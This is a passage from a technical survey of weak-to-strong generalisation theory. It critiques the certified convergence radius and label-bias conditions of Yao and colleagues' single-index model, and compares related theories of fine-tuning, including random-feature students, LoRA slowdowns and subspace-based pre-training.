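The well-behaved part of the region is narrower for higher exponents, but none of these angles depends on the dimension. The certified radius is most fairly compared with the angles at which the curvature and the rate of approach fall by half, because Yao and colleagues also let the curvature fall by half and account for rescaling. For the cubic, the exact values are 23 degrees for the curvature and 41 degrees for the rate of approach.

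About 80 per cent of the tanh link's variance comes from its degree-3 Hermite component. On spike-free inputs, its loss is convex up to an angle of about 31° from the target, while its certified radius is 1.1°.

Much of this difference comes from one step in the proof. Moving **w** away from the target raises the curvature contribution of some inputs and lowers that of others. These changes cancel to first order along the path to the target, so the true curvature falls in proportion to the square of the distance. The proof takes the absolute value of each change before averaging, which removes the cancellation, so its bound falls in proportion to the distance itself and is far too pessimistic at small distances. The proof then uses the largest possible values of all three derivatives of *f*, even though few inputs come close to them.

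Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is conservative and say they aim to prove that a region of fixed size exists. The recalculated tanh example still gives such a region.

### When flow reaches the target from the whole hemisphere

Exact flow also reaches the target from the same hemisphere for other links. Damian and colleagues write the average gradient as a sum over the link's Hermite components, where each term is the component's squared coefficient times a power of the overlap. The squared coefficients are never negative, so when the overlap is positive, every component pulls towards the target.

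For odd links with exponent 1, the region is larger still. All the powers of the overlap in the sum are even, so the pull remains positive on the far side of the equator. The flow therefore converges to the target from every starting point except the one exactly opposite it.

This argument assumes that the learner uses the correct link function. If it uses a different one, the squared coefficients become products of the two links' coefficients, which can be negative. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the true link and the learner's link have the same sign on the degree-2 component but opposite signs on the degree-4 component. The loss is then −*m*² + *m*⁴ plus a constant, and its minimum is at an overlap of 1/√2. Training therefore settles 45 degrees from the target, even if it starts very close to it.

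Gradient flow can also take a long time to reach the target. For the cubic, the time to go from a starting overlap *m*₀ to an overlap of 0.9 is the integral of 1/(3*m*²(1 − *m*²)) from *m*₀ to 0.9. This takes about three times as long from a starting angle of 80 degrees as from 60, and about 32 times as long from 89 as from 60. Noisy training takes even longer from the wider angles because it also needs smaller steps there.

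With enough data, noisy training follows the exact flow. Ben Arous and colleagues prove this for any fixed starting overlap above zero, if the number of samples per dimension, α, grows without limit, however slowly, and αδ² tends to zero. The largest gap during the run between the actual overlap and the one predicted by the average gradient then tends to zero. So for spike-free inputs and correct labels, any fixed starting angle below 90 degrees eventually lies inside the practical region.

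### The "50-degree" measurement

Yao and colleagues say the region extends to about 50 degrees in practice. They got this figure by simulating pre-training and measuring the gradient at the points PCA reached. They set both the task alignment ρ and the supervisor's overlap with the target to 0.65, and used the link 2 tanh³*z*. By the fourth step of PCA's repeated multiplication, **w** had settled at a nearly constant angle from the target.

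The choice of ρ determines that angle. If PCA finds the spike accurately, **w** ends on the spike, which for ρ = 0.65 is arccos 0.65, or 49.5 degrees, from the target. With ρ = 0.3, **w** would have ended about 73 degrees away. So 50 degrees is an angle that Yao and colleagues tested, and they did not try wider angles to find the edge of the region.

At each point they measured the pull, the component of the average gradient step under correct labels that points along the sphere towards the target. They also measured the label bias φ, the length of the difference between the average gradients under the supervisor's labels and under correct ones.

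| λ | Angle to target | Pull | Label bias φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.1° | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| 15 | about 49.5° | 0.245 | 0.288 |
| 30 | about 49.5° | 0.185 | 0.218 |

At λ = 5 the angle is wider because **w** was not exactly aligned with the spike. An angle of 55.1 degrees corresponds to an overlap with the spike of about 0.88. Pull and bias both fall as λ rises because a stronger spike moves more inputs into the flat tails of the link, where the gradient is close to zero.

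For a start exactly on the spike, the pull has a simple formula:

√(1 − ρ²) · E[*f* ′(**w**·**x**) *f* ′(**v\***·**x**)].

The formula gives 0.245 at λ = 15 and 0.180 at λ = 30, close to the measured values. This simulation could not have found an edge, because the link 2 tanh³*z* never decreases, so both slopes in the formula are at least zero and the pull is positive for every ρ below 1. For a spike at a right angle to the target, with λ = 15, the formula gives a pull of 0.32, larger than at 49.5 degrees.

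This link is increasing, so it has exponent 1, although Yao and colleagues call it a "hard concept". The link is also odd, so on spike-free inputs exact flow would reach the target from any start except the opposite point. The measurement provides little information about the links with exponent 3 or more that the theorem covers.

The measurements also do not show that training on the supervisor's labels would succeed from these points. The bias is larger than the pull in every row, so a bias pointing directly away from the target would cancel the pull. Yao and colleagues regard the cases with λ = 15 and λ = 30 as favourable because the strong convexity constant μ exceeds φ there, but their theorem requires a larger gap between the two. For the region to reach an overlap of 0.65, φ could be at most 0.42μ.

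### Runs from different starting angles

Yao and colleagues' 200-dimensional simulations with the cubic link included fine-tuning from several starting points. The results suggest that the edge of the region of convergence depends on how long training lasts and how large the steps are.

In the 30-step experiment, Yao and colleagues estimated that a student needed an alignment of about 0.6, or 53 degrees, to beat the supervisor. In the learning-rate experiment, the student with ρ = 0.4 succeeded from 66 degrees, so a start that fails in one experiment can succeed in another. That student used learning rates of 0.0001 or more, compared with 0.00004 in the 30-step experiment.

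The formula for the pull helps to explain why the learning rate matters so much. For the cubic link and a start on the spike, it becomes

9ρ²√(1 − ρ²) · (λ² + 2(1 + λ)²).

With λ = 15, as in the main simulations, and ρ = 0.4, this is about 970. A step along the sphere with a learning rate of 0.0001 then turns **w** by 5 to 6 degrees, so a few dozen steps can cover the distance. With a learning rate of 0.01, a single step turns it by 84 degrees, well past the target. Every run above roughly that rate failed, which fits this estimate. At ρ = 0.1 the pull is about 15 times weaker than at ρ = 0.4, so the same number of steps turns **w** much less.

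Another experiment compared starting overlaps of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 (angles of 84, 66, 46 and 26 degrees) over 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001.

- From 0.1, the student never became more accurate than its supervisor.
- From 0.7 and 0.9, the error fell quickly and then levelled off. With further training it rose slowly towards the supervisor's level.

In the two successful runs, the students started closer to the target than the supervisor was, at distances of 0.77 and 0.45 compared with 1. The same was true of the best starts in the 30-step experiment. Yao and colleagues describe the successful runs as breaking through the supervisor's baseline, but the runs show only that training can improve a good start.

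The description of this experiment omits how the four starts were oriented relative to the spike. Their orientation could affect the results, since the two hand-picked starts of Jones-McCormick and colleagues behaved very differently despite having equal overlap. With spiked inputs, the region may not be a round cap, so a single angle may not describe its edge.

The noise in these simulations is probably also much lower than in the theorem. Yao and colleagues estimate average gradients from 50,000 samples, or 250 per dimension, and the fine-tuning runs appear to use these averages. Training that uses each example once, one per step, could hardly make such progress in 30 steps, because 30 examples are far fewer than the 200 dimensions. The simulations therefore mainly show where the average gradient leads and how large the steps can be. They provide less information about the noise that makes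 random starts fail.

### How the practical radius depends on training

When the inputs are spike-free and the labels are correct, the earlier heuristic for the value of a better start also gives a rough estimate of the practical radius. The step size and the amount of data both limit this radius.

For the cubic, the pull outweighs the effect of rescaling only if the overlap is above roughly δ, ignoring constants. With δ = 0.5, for example, the region's edge is at an overlap of about 0.5, and adding data does not move it. Smaller steps widen the region, but training then needs more samples to cover the same distance.

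If the learner always uses the best step size, the number of samples sets the limit. Solving the earlier formula for the overlap shows that a budget of α samples per dimension is enough for overlaps down to about

*m* ≈ α^(−1/(2(*k* − 2))).

The table converts this into angles.

| Samples per dimension | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72° | 56° | 30° |
| 100 | 84° | 72° | 41° |
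| 10,000 | 89.4° | 84° | 56° |

The missing constants could change these angles considerably, especially in the top row, so the differences between the columns are more informative. With 100 samples per dimension, training on the cubic link can start anywhere on the target's side of the sphere except in a thin band around the equator, while a link with exponent 10 needs a start within about 41 degrees of the target. A hundred times more data widens this range to 56 degrees.

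The practical radius for a hard link can therefore range from a few tens of degrees to almost 90, depending on the link, the noise and the amount of training. Most of these radii are far larger than the certified radius of about one degree, which makes the region much easier for pre-training to reach. For a spike with ρ = 0.65, even perfect PCA ends 49.5 degrees from the target. That is well outside the certified region but within the estimated practical region for the cubic link at every budget in the table.

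## What happens when the labels come from a flawed supervisor

Using a weak model's labels trains the student to match the weak model. In the setting of Yao and colleagues, the supervisor has a unit vector **s** and gives each input **x** the label *f*(**s**·**x**). The student's average loss on these labels is zero at **w** = **s** and, for the links considered here, positive everywhere else. The true target **v\*** affects the labels only through its overlap with **s**.

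All the earlier results about training on correct labels therefore apply with **s** in place of **v\***. Given a good enough start, small steps and unlimited data, the student converges to the supervisor and makes exactly the same errors.

The "strong" student in this model also has no more capacity than its supervisor, since each is a single unit vector with the same link function. Its only advantage is its starting point, and whether it outperforms the supervisor depends on its position when training stops.

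### Does the theorem prove that the student wins?

The convergence theorem shows that the student stays in the certified region, and it bounds the student's expected squared distance from the target. This would prove weak-to-strong generalisation only if the bound were below the supervisor's squared distance from the target. Yao and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it takes only a few lines to derive from their definitions.

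Let *r*ₛ be the distance from **s** to **v\***, and consider a student sitting exactly at **s**. Its average gradient under the supervisor's labels is zero, because it reproduces them perfectly. Correct labels can change the average gradient by at most the label bias φ, so at **s** the gradient under correct labels has length at most φ. If **s** lies in the certified region, one-point convexity also requires that gradient to have length at least μ*r*ₛ. Together these give

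φ/μ ≥ *r*ₛ.

The theorem's bound never drops below *r*ₛ², the supervisor's squared distance, however long training lasts. The bound is a weighted average of the error floor *D*∞ and ζ², the squared radius of the region. The floor contains the term 2φ²/μ², so it is at least 2*r*ₛ², and ζ² is at least *r*ₛ² because the supervisor is inside the region.

Replacing ζ in the recursion with the student's actual starting distance helps only if the student starts closer to the target than the supervisor is. The bound then starts below *r*ₛ² and rises towards the floor. This guarantees that the student stays closer than the supervisor for a while, but not that training produced this advantage.

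An exact calculation is possible for Hermite links on spike-free inputs, and it makes the gap wider. For a Hermite link of degree *k*, scaled to variance 1, the average of *f*(**w**·**x**)*f*(**s**·**x**) is (**w**·**s**)ᵏ. Differentiating this for both sets of labels gives the label bias at any point. At **w** = **v\*** its length is

*k*√(1 − 2*c*ᵏ + *c*²ᵏ⁻²),

where *c* is the overlap between supervisor and target. For a supervisor close to the target this is about *k* *r*ₛ. The strong convexity constant μ is half the curvature at the target, or *k*/2, so φ/μ is at least about 2*r*ₛ and the floor is at least about 8*r*ₛ².

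The theorem also requires φ to be at most μζ/2. Combined with φ ≥ 2μ*r*ₛ, this gives *r*ₛ ≤ ζ/4. So the theorem applies only if the supervisor is within about a quarter of the certified radius, and it then guarantees that the student stays within the full radius. This limits the damage from training on slightly wrong labels, but it does not show that the student surpasses its supervisor.

### Could the supervisor lie outside the region?

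Yao and colleagues offer an argument that would avoid this problem. They say a weak supervisor has systematic errors and "cannot be guaranteed to reside within" the region, whereas the pre-trained student provably stays inside. If the supervisor were outside, the student would be closer to the target, and the theorem would prove a gain.

For a Hermite link on spike-free inputs, a supervisor outside the region violates the theorem's condition on φ by a wide margin, because the expression for the label bias grows steadily as the supervisor moves away from the target. With the cubic link and a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5, the value in most of the paper's simulations, the bias is at least 2.7 and μ is 1.5. The condition would then require ζ to be at least 3.6, but points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart.

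The proof gives no certified radius for Hermite links because their derivatives are unbounded. The corrected tanh link has a certified radius of 1.1 degrees and allows φ to be at most about 0.0005. With inputs that have almost no spike, a supervisor can meet that limit only within about 0.3 degrees of the target. Between about 0.3 and 85 degrees, the component of the bias along the sphere is too large, and beyond that the component along **v\*** is too large, at roughly 0.035.

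These calculations don't cover strongly spiked inputs or every link, so there may be a case where the argument works, but Yao and colleagues don't give one.

### Why the student can be ahead for a while

The student can still outperform its supervisor during training. On spike-free inputs, the loss under the supervisor's labels depends only on the overlap of **w** with **s**, so the average gradient moves **w** along the shortest arc on the sphere towards **s**. Some points on that arc may be closer to **v\*** than both the student's starting point and **s**.

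Suppose the start and the supervisor are each 10 degrees from the target, in perpendicular directions. They are then 14.1 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the arc between them is 7.1 degrees from the target. At the midpoint, the student has half of each error, and perpendicular errors combine to less than their sum. Averaging two independent measurements reduces error for the same reason.

The gain shrinks as the directions of the two errors get closer. If they are 60 degrees apart, the closest approach is 8.7 degrees, and if they coincide there is no gain. A supervisor that learned from the same data as the student might well err towards the same spike, which would make the perpendicular example optimistic.

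Now let the start have overlap *p* with the target and the supervisor overlap *q*. If their errors are unrelated, the overlap between start and supervisor is *pq*, and the highest overlap *M* with the target anywhere on the arc satisfies

*M*² = (*p*² + *q*² − 2*p*²*q*²) / (1 − *p*²*q*²).

The table applies this to a supervisor with *q* = 0.5, which is 60 degrees from the target.

| Starting overlap *p* | Starting angle | Smallest angle on the way |
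|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 59.6° |
| 0.3 | 72.5° | 56.7° |
| 0.5 | 60.0° | 50.8° |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 41.3° |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 25.0° |

From every start in the table, training passes through a point closer to the target than the supervisor is, even from the two starts that are further away than the supervisor. Training can therefore produce a model better than its supervisor from a start that is worse, but the start has to contain some information about the target. For a random start in 10,000 dimensions, *p* is about 0.01 and the possible gain is less than a hundredth of a degree.

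By contrast, when the start is very good (0.9), training on the supervisor's labels improves the angle by less than one degree at best, and continuing to the end worsens it by 34 degrees.

A flawed supervisor also slows training, because the strength of the initial pull depends on the overlap with **s**, which is only *pq*. With *p* = *q* = 0.5 and the cubic link, the initial pull is about a quarter of what correct labels would give. By the earlier rule of thumb, the student then needs 16 samples per dimension instead of 4.

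### Early stopping

Since the lead is temporary, the student has to stop before it reaches **s**, but the timing doesn't have to be very precise. Close to the supervisor, the pull is proportional to the remaining distance, so each halving of that distance takes about equally long. In the example with two 10-degree errors, the student's distance from the target falls from 10 degrees to 7.1 in the first halving, then rises more slowly, to 7.9 after the second, 8.8 after the third and 9.4 after the fourth.

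The late rise in error in the 2,000-step simulation fits this pattern. Yao and colleagues describe it as overfitting to the supervisor's noise. Overfitting usually means fitting random features of a finite sample, which more data fixes. This rise would happen even with unlimited data, because the loss is lowest at the supervisor.

The bound describes a fast approach followed by a plateau at *D*∞, so it does not predict the rise. But *D*∞ is only an upper limit, so a student that drifts back to the supervisor is still consistent with the theorem.

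The supervisor's labels alone are not enough to determine when to stop training the student, because the student's loss on them keeps falling until it reaches **s**. At the start, the labels can be used to estimate the student's overlap with the supervisor, but an overlap of 0.25 could mean that both have an overlap of 0.5 with the target, or that the student has 0.9 and the supervisor 0.28. In the first case the student should move 38 of the 75 degrees toward the supervisor, and in the second it should stop after 3 or 4. Distinguishing these cases requires some correct labels or other knowledge of which model is closer to the target.

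### Varying the start and the supervisor in simulation

With spiked inputs the path is no longer a simple arc, so the simulations are a useful check. The main simulation varied ρ and used a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5. Students with ρ above 0.5 were ahead of the supervisor before training began.

A fair test of fine-tuning would compare each student with its own starting point. If the threshold of about 0.6 that Yao and colleagues estimated is accurate, students with ρ between 0.5 and 0.6 started ahead of the supervisor and finished behind it, so 30 steps of training on its labels made them worse. The learning-rate experiment is better evidence that training helps, because a student with ρ = 0.4 started behind its supervisor and overtook it.

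The task in the main simulation is also not hard by the paper's own definition, which requires the average slope of the link to be zero. The spike gives *z*³ − 3*z* a linear part, and for λ = 15 the average slope is 45ρ². At ρ = 0.5 the slope is 11.25, and a linear function of *z* explains nearly half of the label variance.

Ordinary linear regression of correct labels on the inputs would then recover **v\*** from order *d* samples, with no pre-training. (The same regression on the supervisor's labels would recover **s**.) One-pass gradient descent from a random start may still fail on this problem, because the spike pushes **w** away, as Jones-McCormick and colleagues describe. But that would be a weakness of the training rule, and the simulation can't show that learning this kind of concept requires a warm start.

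Yao and colleagues also varied the quality of the supervisor. They could not directly set φ, the quantity in their condition, so they changed the supervisor's overlap with the target from 0.05 to 0.95 at each of several values of ρ. The student's final error generally fell as the supervisor improved. The error of well pre-trained students quickly dropped below the supervisor's, while poorly pre-trained students improved slowly and did not outperform even a very accurate supervisor.

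The first result is what we would expect from a student moving towards **s**. The second is probably due to the weak initial pull. If their errors are unrelated, a start with an overlap of 0.1 with the target has an overlap of only about 0.095 with a supervisor at 0.95, so almost perfect labels barely move it in a short run. On spike-free inputs it would reach **s** with more training.

The supervisor also becomes harder to beat as it improves. At an overlap of 0.05, the supervisor is 87 degrees from the target, and a student that starts at 0.7 is much closer to it before any training. At 0.95, the supervisor is 18.2 degrees away, and by the formula for *M* the same student can get to 17.4 degrees at best on spike-free inputs.

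None of these supervisors comes close to meeting the theorem's condition on φ. The drift budget keeps the certified radius below 12 degrees for every link, so a quarter of that radius is less than 3 degrees. The experiment supports the general idea that better labels and better starts both help, but it doesn't test the condition on φ.

### Winning without a pre-trained direction

In several theories, weak-to-strong generalisation arises without pre-training. Yao and colleagues call pre-training "the essential prerequisite" for the effect, but they acknowledge these theories in an appendix and restrict their claim to language models, where they argue that pre-training is what makes the effect reliable.

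*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest counterexample. The teacher and student are both two-layer networks, each with a random, fixed first layer, so training changes only the output weights. The student is much wider than the teacher, starts with all its output weights at zero, and is trained only on the teacher's labels.

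The student outperforms its teacher because gradient descent learns some kinds of function much faster than others. By training time *t*, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λᵢ*t*) of the labels' component along the network's *i*-th natural pattern, where λᵢ is large for simple patterns and small for complicated ones. (These λᵢ are unrelated to the spike strength.) The true function consists of simple patterns. A narrow teacher can't represent it exactly, and most of the resulting error is in the complicated patterns. If training stops at the right time, the student has learned the simple patterns and hardly any of the complicated ones.

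In a simulation with 32-dimensional inputs, a student with 16,384 units learned from teachers with 16 to 256 units. The student's lowest loss was about 1.18 × L^1.85, where L is the teacher's loss, so a teacher with a loss of 0.1 would produce a student with a lowest loss of about 0.017. When training ran to convergence, the student copied the teacher and the gain disappeared.

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that if the target function has an average square of 1, the student's loss is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's loss, no matter when training stops. In a chain of students, each trained on the previous one's labels, the loss can't fall below a quarter of the square of the first teacher's loss. A teacher that has learned almost nothing therefore can't produce a good student. These limits assume that the student starts from zero. They don't apply to a pre-trained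 student, which could start at the target and have no error.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives how the student's error changes during training in the same model. It splits the error into a bias, which falls as the student learns the target, and a variance, which rises as the student learns errors caused by the teacher's random features. The total starts at the error of an untrained student and ends at the teacher's error, but it can be far lower in between. If the target's patterns all have the same degree of complexity, stopping at the best time reduces the student's error to the order of the square of the teacher's error, which is the best the limit allows. If the target mixes several degrees, the improvement can be smaller because each component has a different best stopping time. These results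 assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which the simulations support.

This mechanism also needs early stopping, as the single-index model does, but the student's advantage has a different source. The single-index student starts with a partly correct answer from pre-training and mixes it with the supervisor's, while the random-feature student has only a bias toward simple functions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* finds a similar sequence in a two-layer convolutional network taught by a linear one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, and overtraining can then undo some of the gain.

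Early stopping is unnecessary if the student cannot copy the supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) considers a student that picks, from a convex set of functions, the one closest to the supervisor's labels. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, as it does when fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer. If the set also contains the true function, the student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the squared error between the student and the supervisor's labels. The proof uses an inequality form of the Pythagorean theorem, which applies because the lines from the student's function to the supervisor's and to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees.

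In this account, pre-training still has to supply a representation that can express the true function. Medvedev and colleagues also object that a student that can't express its teacher's function may be different from the teacher rather than stronger. For the single-index model, the result does not guarantee any improvement over the supervisor, because the student can reach the supervisor's direction and the misfit after full training is therefore zero.

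Moniri and Hassani, in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe other ways a student can outperform its teacher. In linear regression, the student can compensate when the teacher's penalty on large weights was too weak. If the teacher's penalty was already at or above its best value, the student can do better only if its own penalty is better matched to the task, for example because pre-training has identified which directions matter.

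Their non-linear example is the closest to the theory of Yao and colleagues. The labels depend on an easy direction and a hard one. The student has already learned the hard direction in pre-training, while the teacher learns only the easy one. After a single large-batch gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student has learned the easy direction and kept the hard one, but too much training on those labels can erase the hard direction. The teacher's labels thus add a direction the student lacked, which is a reason to fine-tune even when the student's start is excellent.

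Choosing the number of teacher labels can replace choosing when to stop training. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student can outperform its teacher without early stopping or extra regularisation. In one regime, it does so only if the number of labels falls within a certain range, because too many pass on the teacher's noise. In another, a sufficiently wide student outperforms the teacher, and more labels help.

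## Other models of fine-tuning and what they require of the start

In other theories of fine-tuning, pre-training supplies part of the weight vector, a list of relevant features, or a subspace that contains the target, instead of a direction within a fixed angle of the target. In several of them, the direction that fine-tuning must learn starts at random, and training still succeeds with few samples.

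### A subspace that contains the target

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a reward model, a network that scores answers. The correct score is a sum of single-index functions, one per task, each with its own direction. In the strong model, pre-training has narrowed each task's direction down to a subspace of dimension *s* but hasn't identified the direction itself.

A random unit vector in the right subspace has an overlap of about 1/√*s* with the target. In the paper's simulation, with *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128, the overlap is 0.088, which corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees, compared with 88 degrees for a fully random start. The theory lets *s* grow with *d*. As *s* grows, the angle approaches 90 degrees, so the start eventually lies outside any cap of fixed size around the target.

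On its own, this start does little to reduce the number of samples needed. If the labelled inputs vary in all *d* dimensions, the paper's bound for one-pass training is *d*^(*k*/2) · *s*^((*k*−2)/2) samples, where *k* is the information exponent. For *k* = 4 this is about 130 million, compared with 1.1 billion for a fully random start. The number is still large because each step still moves **w** along an input with 1,024 dimensions.

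The theorem reduces the number of samples needed to about *s*^(3/2), or 1,400 here, by changing both the inputs and the labels. The strong model generates the inputs, and nearly all of them lie in the target's subspace, so the noise acts in *s* dimensions instead of *d*.

The learner also alters the supervisor's labels. It clips each label *y* to between −1/log *d* and 1/log *d*, then replaces it with *y*·eʸ, which equals *y* + *y*² + *y*³/2 + …. The theorem assumes that the link is an even polynomial with *k* above 2, so the *y*² term lowers the effective exponent to 2, as the label transformations described earlier do. Clipping is necessary because the exponential would otherwise be enormous for a few inputs.

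If the polynomial is not even, the altered labels could have a linear part, which would pull every neuron towards the target regardless of its overlap. This would speed up learning, but it would also move the neurons that represent other tasks. That is probably why the paper calls the even-link assumption essential for preserving other features. Yao and colleagues exclude even links, so no link function satisfies the assumptions of both theorems.

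With an effective exponent of 2, we would expect to need about *s* samples. The extra factor of √*s* comes from the rare inputs that lie outside the subspace, each of which can push **w** far out of it. The proof limits these jumps by using much smaller steps, of order *s*^(−3/2) instead of 1/*s*.

The guarantee also allows the student's overlap with the target to fall short of 1 by as much as the largest of three errors: the supervisor's prediction error, its misalignment with the target, and the fraction of inputs outside the subspace. All three must be at most about 1/√*s*. For *s* = 128, ignoring constants, the supervisor must be within about 24 degrees of the target, and the allowed angle shrinks as *s* grows.

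The theorem therefore does not show that the student ends up closer to the target than its supervisor. The paper describes the result as weak-to-strong generalisation because the student learns the task and keeps its other skills, which the specialised supervisor never had. The count of *s*^(3/2) also excludes the correct labels needed to train the supervisor.

The paper argues that ordinary fine-tuning cannot succeed with so few samples, because any method that uses labelled inputs from all directions needs at least order *d* samples. That lower bound holds only for learners that do not know the subspace. A learner that knows it can project every input onto it without changing the label, which reduces the problem to *s* dimensions. The reduction in samples therefore comes from using the subspace and does not require a weak supervisor.

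In *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) show how a transformer can gain this kind of knowledge by pre-training on many single-index tasks whose directions share one subspace. The transformer then learns a new task from labelled examples in its prompt, without changing any weights. The number of examples it needs depends on the dimension of the subspace and the degree of the link, but not on *d*. The number of pre-training tasks, however, has to grow as a power of *d*. In an experiment with a GPT-2 model and an 8-dimensional subspace, doubling *d* from 16 to 32 barely changed the number of examples the model needed.

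### How fine-tuning can erase other features

A neuron that represents another task can drift towards the target during fine-tuning and lose overlap with its own direction. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* bounds this loss for training on the altered labels. The bound is small if the neuron starts with little overlap with the target's subspace and the other task has either more neurons or less weight in the total score than the target task.

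Fine-tuning on the original labels, with inputs from all directions, can erase such a feature. The pull towards the target then grows as the (*k* − 1)th power of the overlap, so the neurons that start closest to the target reach it first. If the directions of the two tasks overlap by more than about 1/√*s*, neurons from the other task start closer to the target than the target's own neurons, and many of them turn towards it before the model has learned the new task.

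The simulation used the fourth Hermite polynomial and two tasks whose directions had an overlap of 0.3. With altered labels, the target neurons that started with enough overlap and the right signs reached an overlap of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, and the other task's neurons stayed aligned with their own direction. With ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps. By then, neurons from the other task had reached an overlap of about 0.8 with the target, so their overlap with their own direction was at most 0.81.

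The analysis covers only the first layer of the network. According to the paper, fitting the output weights to the supervisor's labels would shrink the weights of unrelated neurons to zero. A feature can therefore survive in the first layer while the model loses the skill that depended on it.

### When stronger pre-training slows fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pre-trained weights and trains a small correction to them. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) shows that a better pre-trained model can be slower to fine-tune with LoRA.

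In this model, pre-training supplies the frozen vector *a***v\***, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The learner predicts *f*((*a***v\*** + *u***w**)·**x**) and trains the number *u* and the unit vector **w**. The vector **w** starts in a random direction, so its overlap *m* with the target is about 1/√*d*, and *u* starts equally small. The inputs have no spike, and the labels are correct.

The mechanism is easiest to see for a linear link. The correction has to supply the missing part, (1 − *a*)**v\***. While *u* and *m* are small, the average gradient changes them at the rates

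d*u*/d*t* = (1 − *a*)*m* − *u* and d*m*/d*t* = (1 − *a*)*u*,

where *t* is the step size times the number of steps. Each quantity grows only because of the other, and the factor linking them is 1 − *a*. When *a* is close to 1, the overlap grows at a rate of only about (1 − *a*)².

Leaving this search phase takes time (τ/2) log *d*, where τ depends on *a*. The table gives τ for the linear link, calculated from these equations.

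| Part already learned, *a* | Initial error, as a share of label variance | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 101 |

In 1,000 dimensions, a model with *a* = 0.1 gets its error below 1 per cent at about *t* = 10. A model with *a* = 0.9 starts with an error of 1 per cent but doesn't leave the search phase until about *t* = 350. The better pre-trained model therefore has the lower error at first, but then has the higher error for a long time. The simulations of Nwemadji and colleagues show the same pattern.

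This is consistent with the earlier results on the value of a close start, because in those models pre-training moves the trainable vector itself closer to the target. Here **w** starts at random regardless of pre-training, and better pre-training only weakens its gradient. The frozen vector already points exactly at the target but is too short, so starting **w** along it would remove the delay. Training all the weights would also remove the delay, because for a linear link the error then shrinks at the same relative rate from every start. If the loss depends only on the product of prediction and label, the frozen weights have no effect on the training of a linear link.

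Smoother links such as the logistic curve behave like the linear one. For ReLU, τ falls slightly until *a* reaches 0.2 and then rises. Odd Hermite links of degree 3 or more are worse, because the factor that couples *u* and *m* is zero for at least one value of *a*, and at that value the search never ends. For the cubic, a short calculation gives a value of 0.32, and in simulations Nwemadji and colleagues saw training slow sharply at 0.325.

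The exact average loss for the cubic shows that this value also separates two outcomes. Above 0.32, gradient flow lengthens the total weight vector until it equals the target, while below 0.32, the correction cancels the frozen vector and the model ends up predicting zero for every input. Nwemadji and colleagues define leaving the search phase by the sizes of *u* and *m*, so both outcomes count as leaving it. To reach the target with the cubic link, pre-training therefore has to supply at least about a third of the target vector, and this minimum is the counterpart of the radius.

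Squaring the labels at the start of fine-tuning removes the stall for odd Hermite links. For the linear link, it also makes stronger pre-training shorten the search instead of lengthening it. The learner then returns to the original labels to finish training.

Nwemadji and colleagues also fine-tuned small vision transformers with LoRA. They pre-trained the models on handwritten letters and compared an early and a late checkpoint, which classified letters with 91.1 and 93.3 per cent accuracy. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning on pictures of clothing, the early checkpoint reached 80.2 per cent and the late one 77.5. The gap was already 2.7 points after 20 epochs and did not close. This makes slow escape a less convincing explanation, since a model that is only slow should eventually catch up. The late checkpoint may have become too specialised in letters.

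### A random correction that is easy to find

A correction to frozen weights can also be easy to learn from a random start. Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, study a two-layer network with *h* neurons whose weight vectors are known from pre-training. The new task shifts all of these vectors along one unknown direction, some forwards and some backwards, and fine-tuning has to find this direction.

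They prove that one-pass training succeeds in order *d* steps, times a power of *h*, whatever the link's information exponent. This is possible because some features are already known. For a cubic neuron whose known part is *z*₁ and whose unknown shift contributes *z*₂, the third Hermite polynomial of their sum contains, up to constant factors, the term 3(*z*₁² − 1)*z*₂, which is linear in *z*₂. Since the learner can compute *z*₁ for every input, the labels provide a signal about the shift even at zero overlap. A cubic neuron without a known part has no such term.

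The power of *h* is 4 if the known features are mutually perpendicular and the shift is comparable in size to the whole weight matrix. It is 3 if the shift is smaller, and the features then only need to differ enough in direction. The learner does not need to know which neurons shift forwards and which backwards. It guesses at random and keeps the guess fixed. If the random start lies on the wrong side, the learner has to train again from the opposite point.

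The shift is assumed to be perpendicular to all the known features, because otherwise several different corrections can fit the data equally well. The shift also has to be limited in size, because a very large one outweighs the known features and brings back the dependence on the information exponent. The start is therefore constrained by the size of the shift relative to the pre-trained weights, not by an angle.

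Dayi and Chen also prove that fine-tuning can take much less computation than learning the same network from scratch. For any *p* above 2, fine-tuning learns some networks in about *d* steps, whereas methods that use labels only by averaging their products with functions of the inputs need about *d*^(*p*/2) queries or extremely precise averages.

In this model, unlike that of Nwemadji and colleagues, the missing part has a known size and lies outside what the pre-trained model has already learned. Better pre-training does not weaken the signal.

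### A list of relevant features

Pre-training can also help by identifying which features matter, even if it gives no useful estimate of their weights. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a linear target in which only *q* of the *d* coefficients are non-zero. The learner represents each coefficient as the product of two trainable weights, which is the simplest form of a diagonal linear network.

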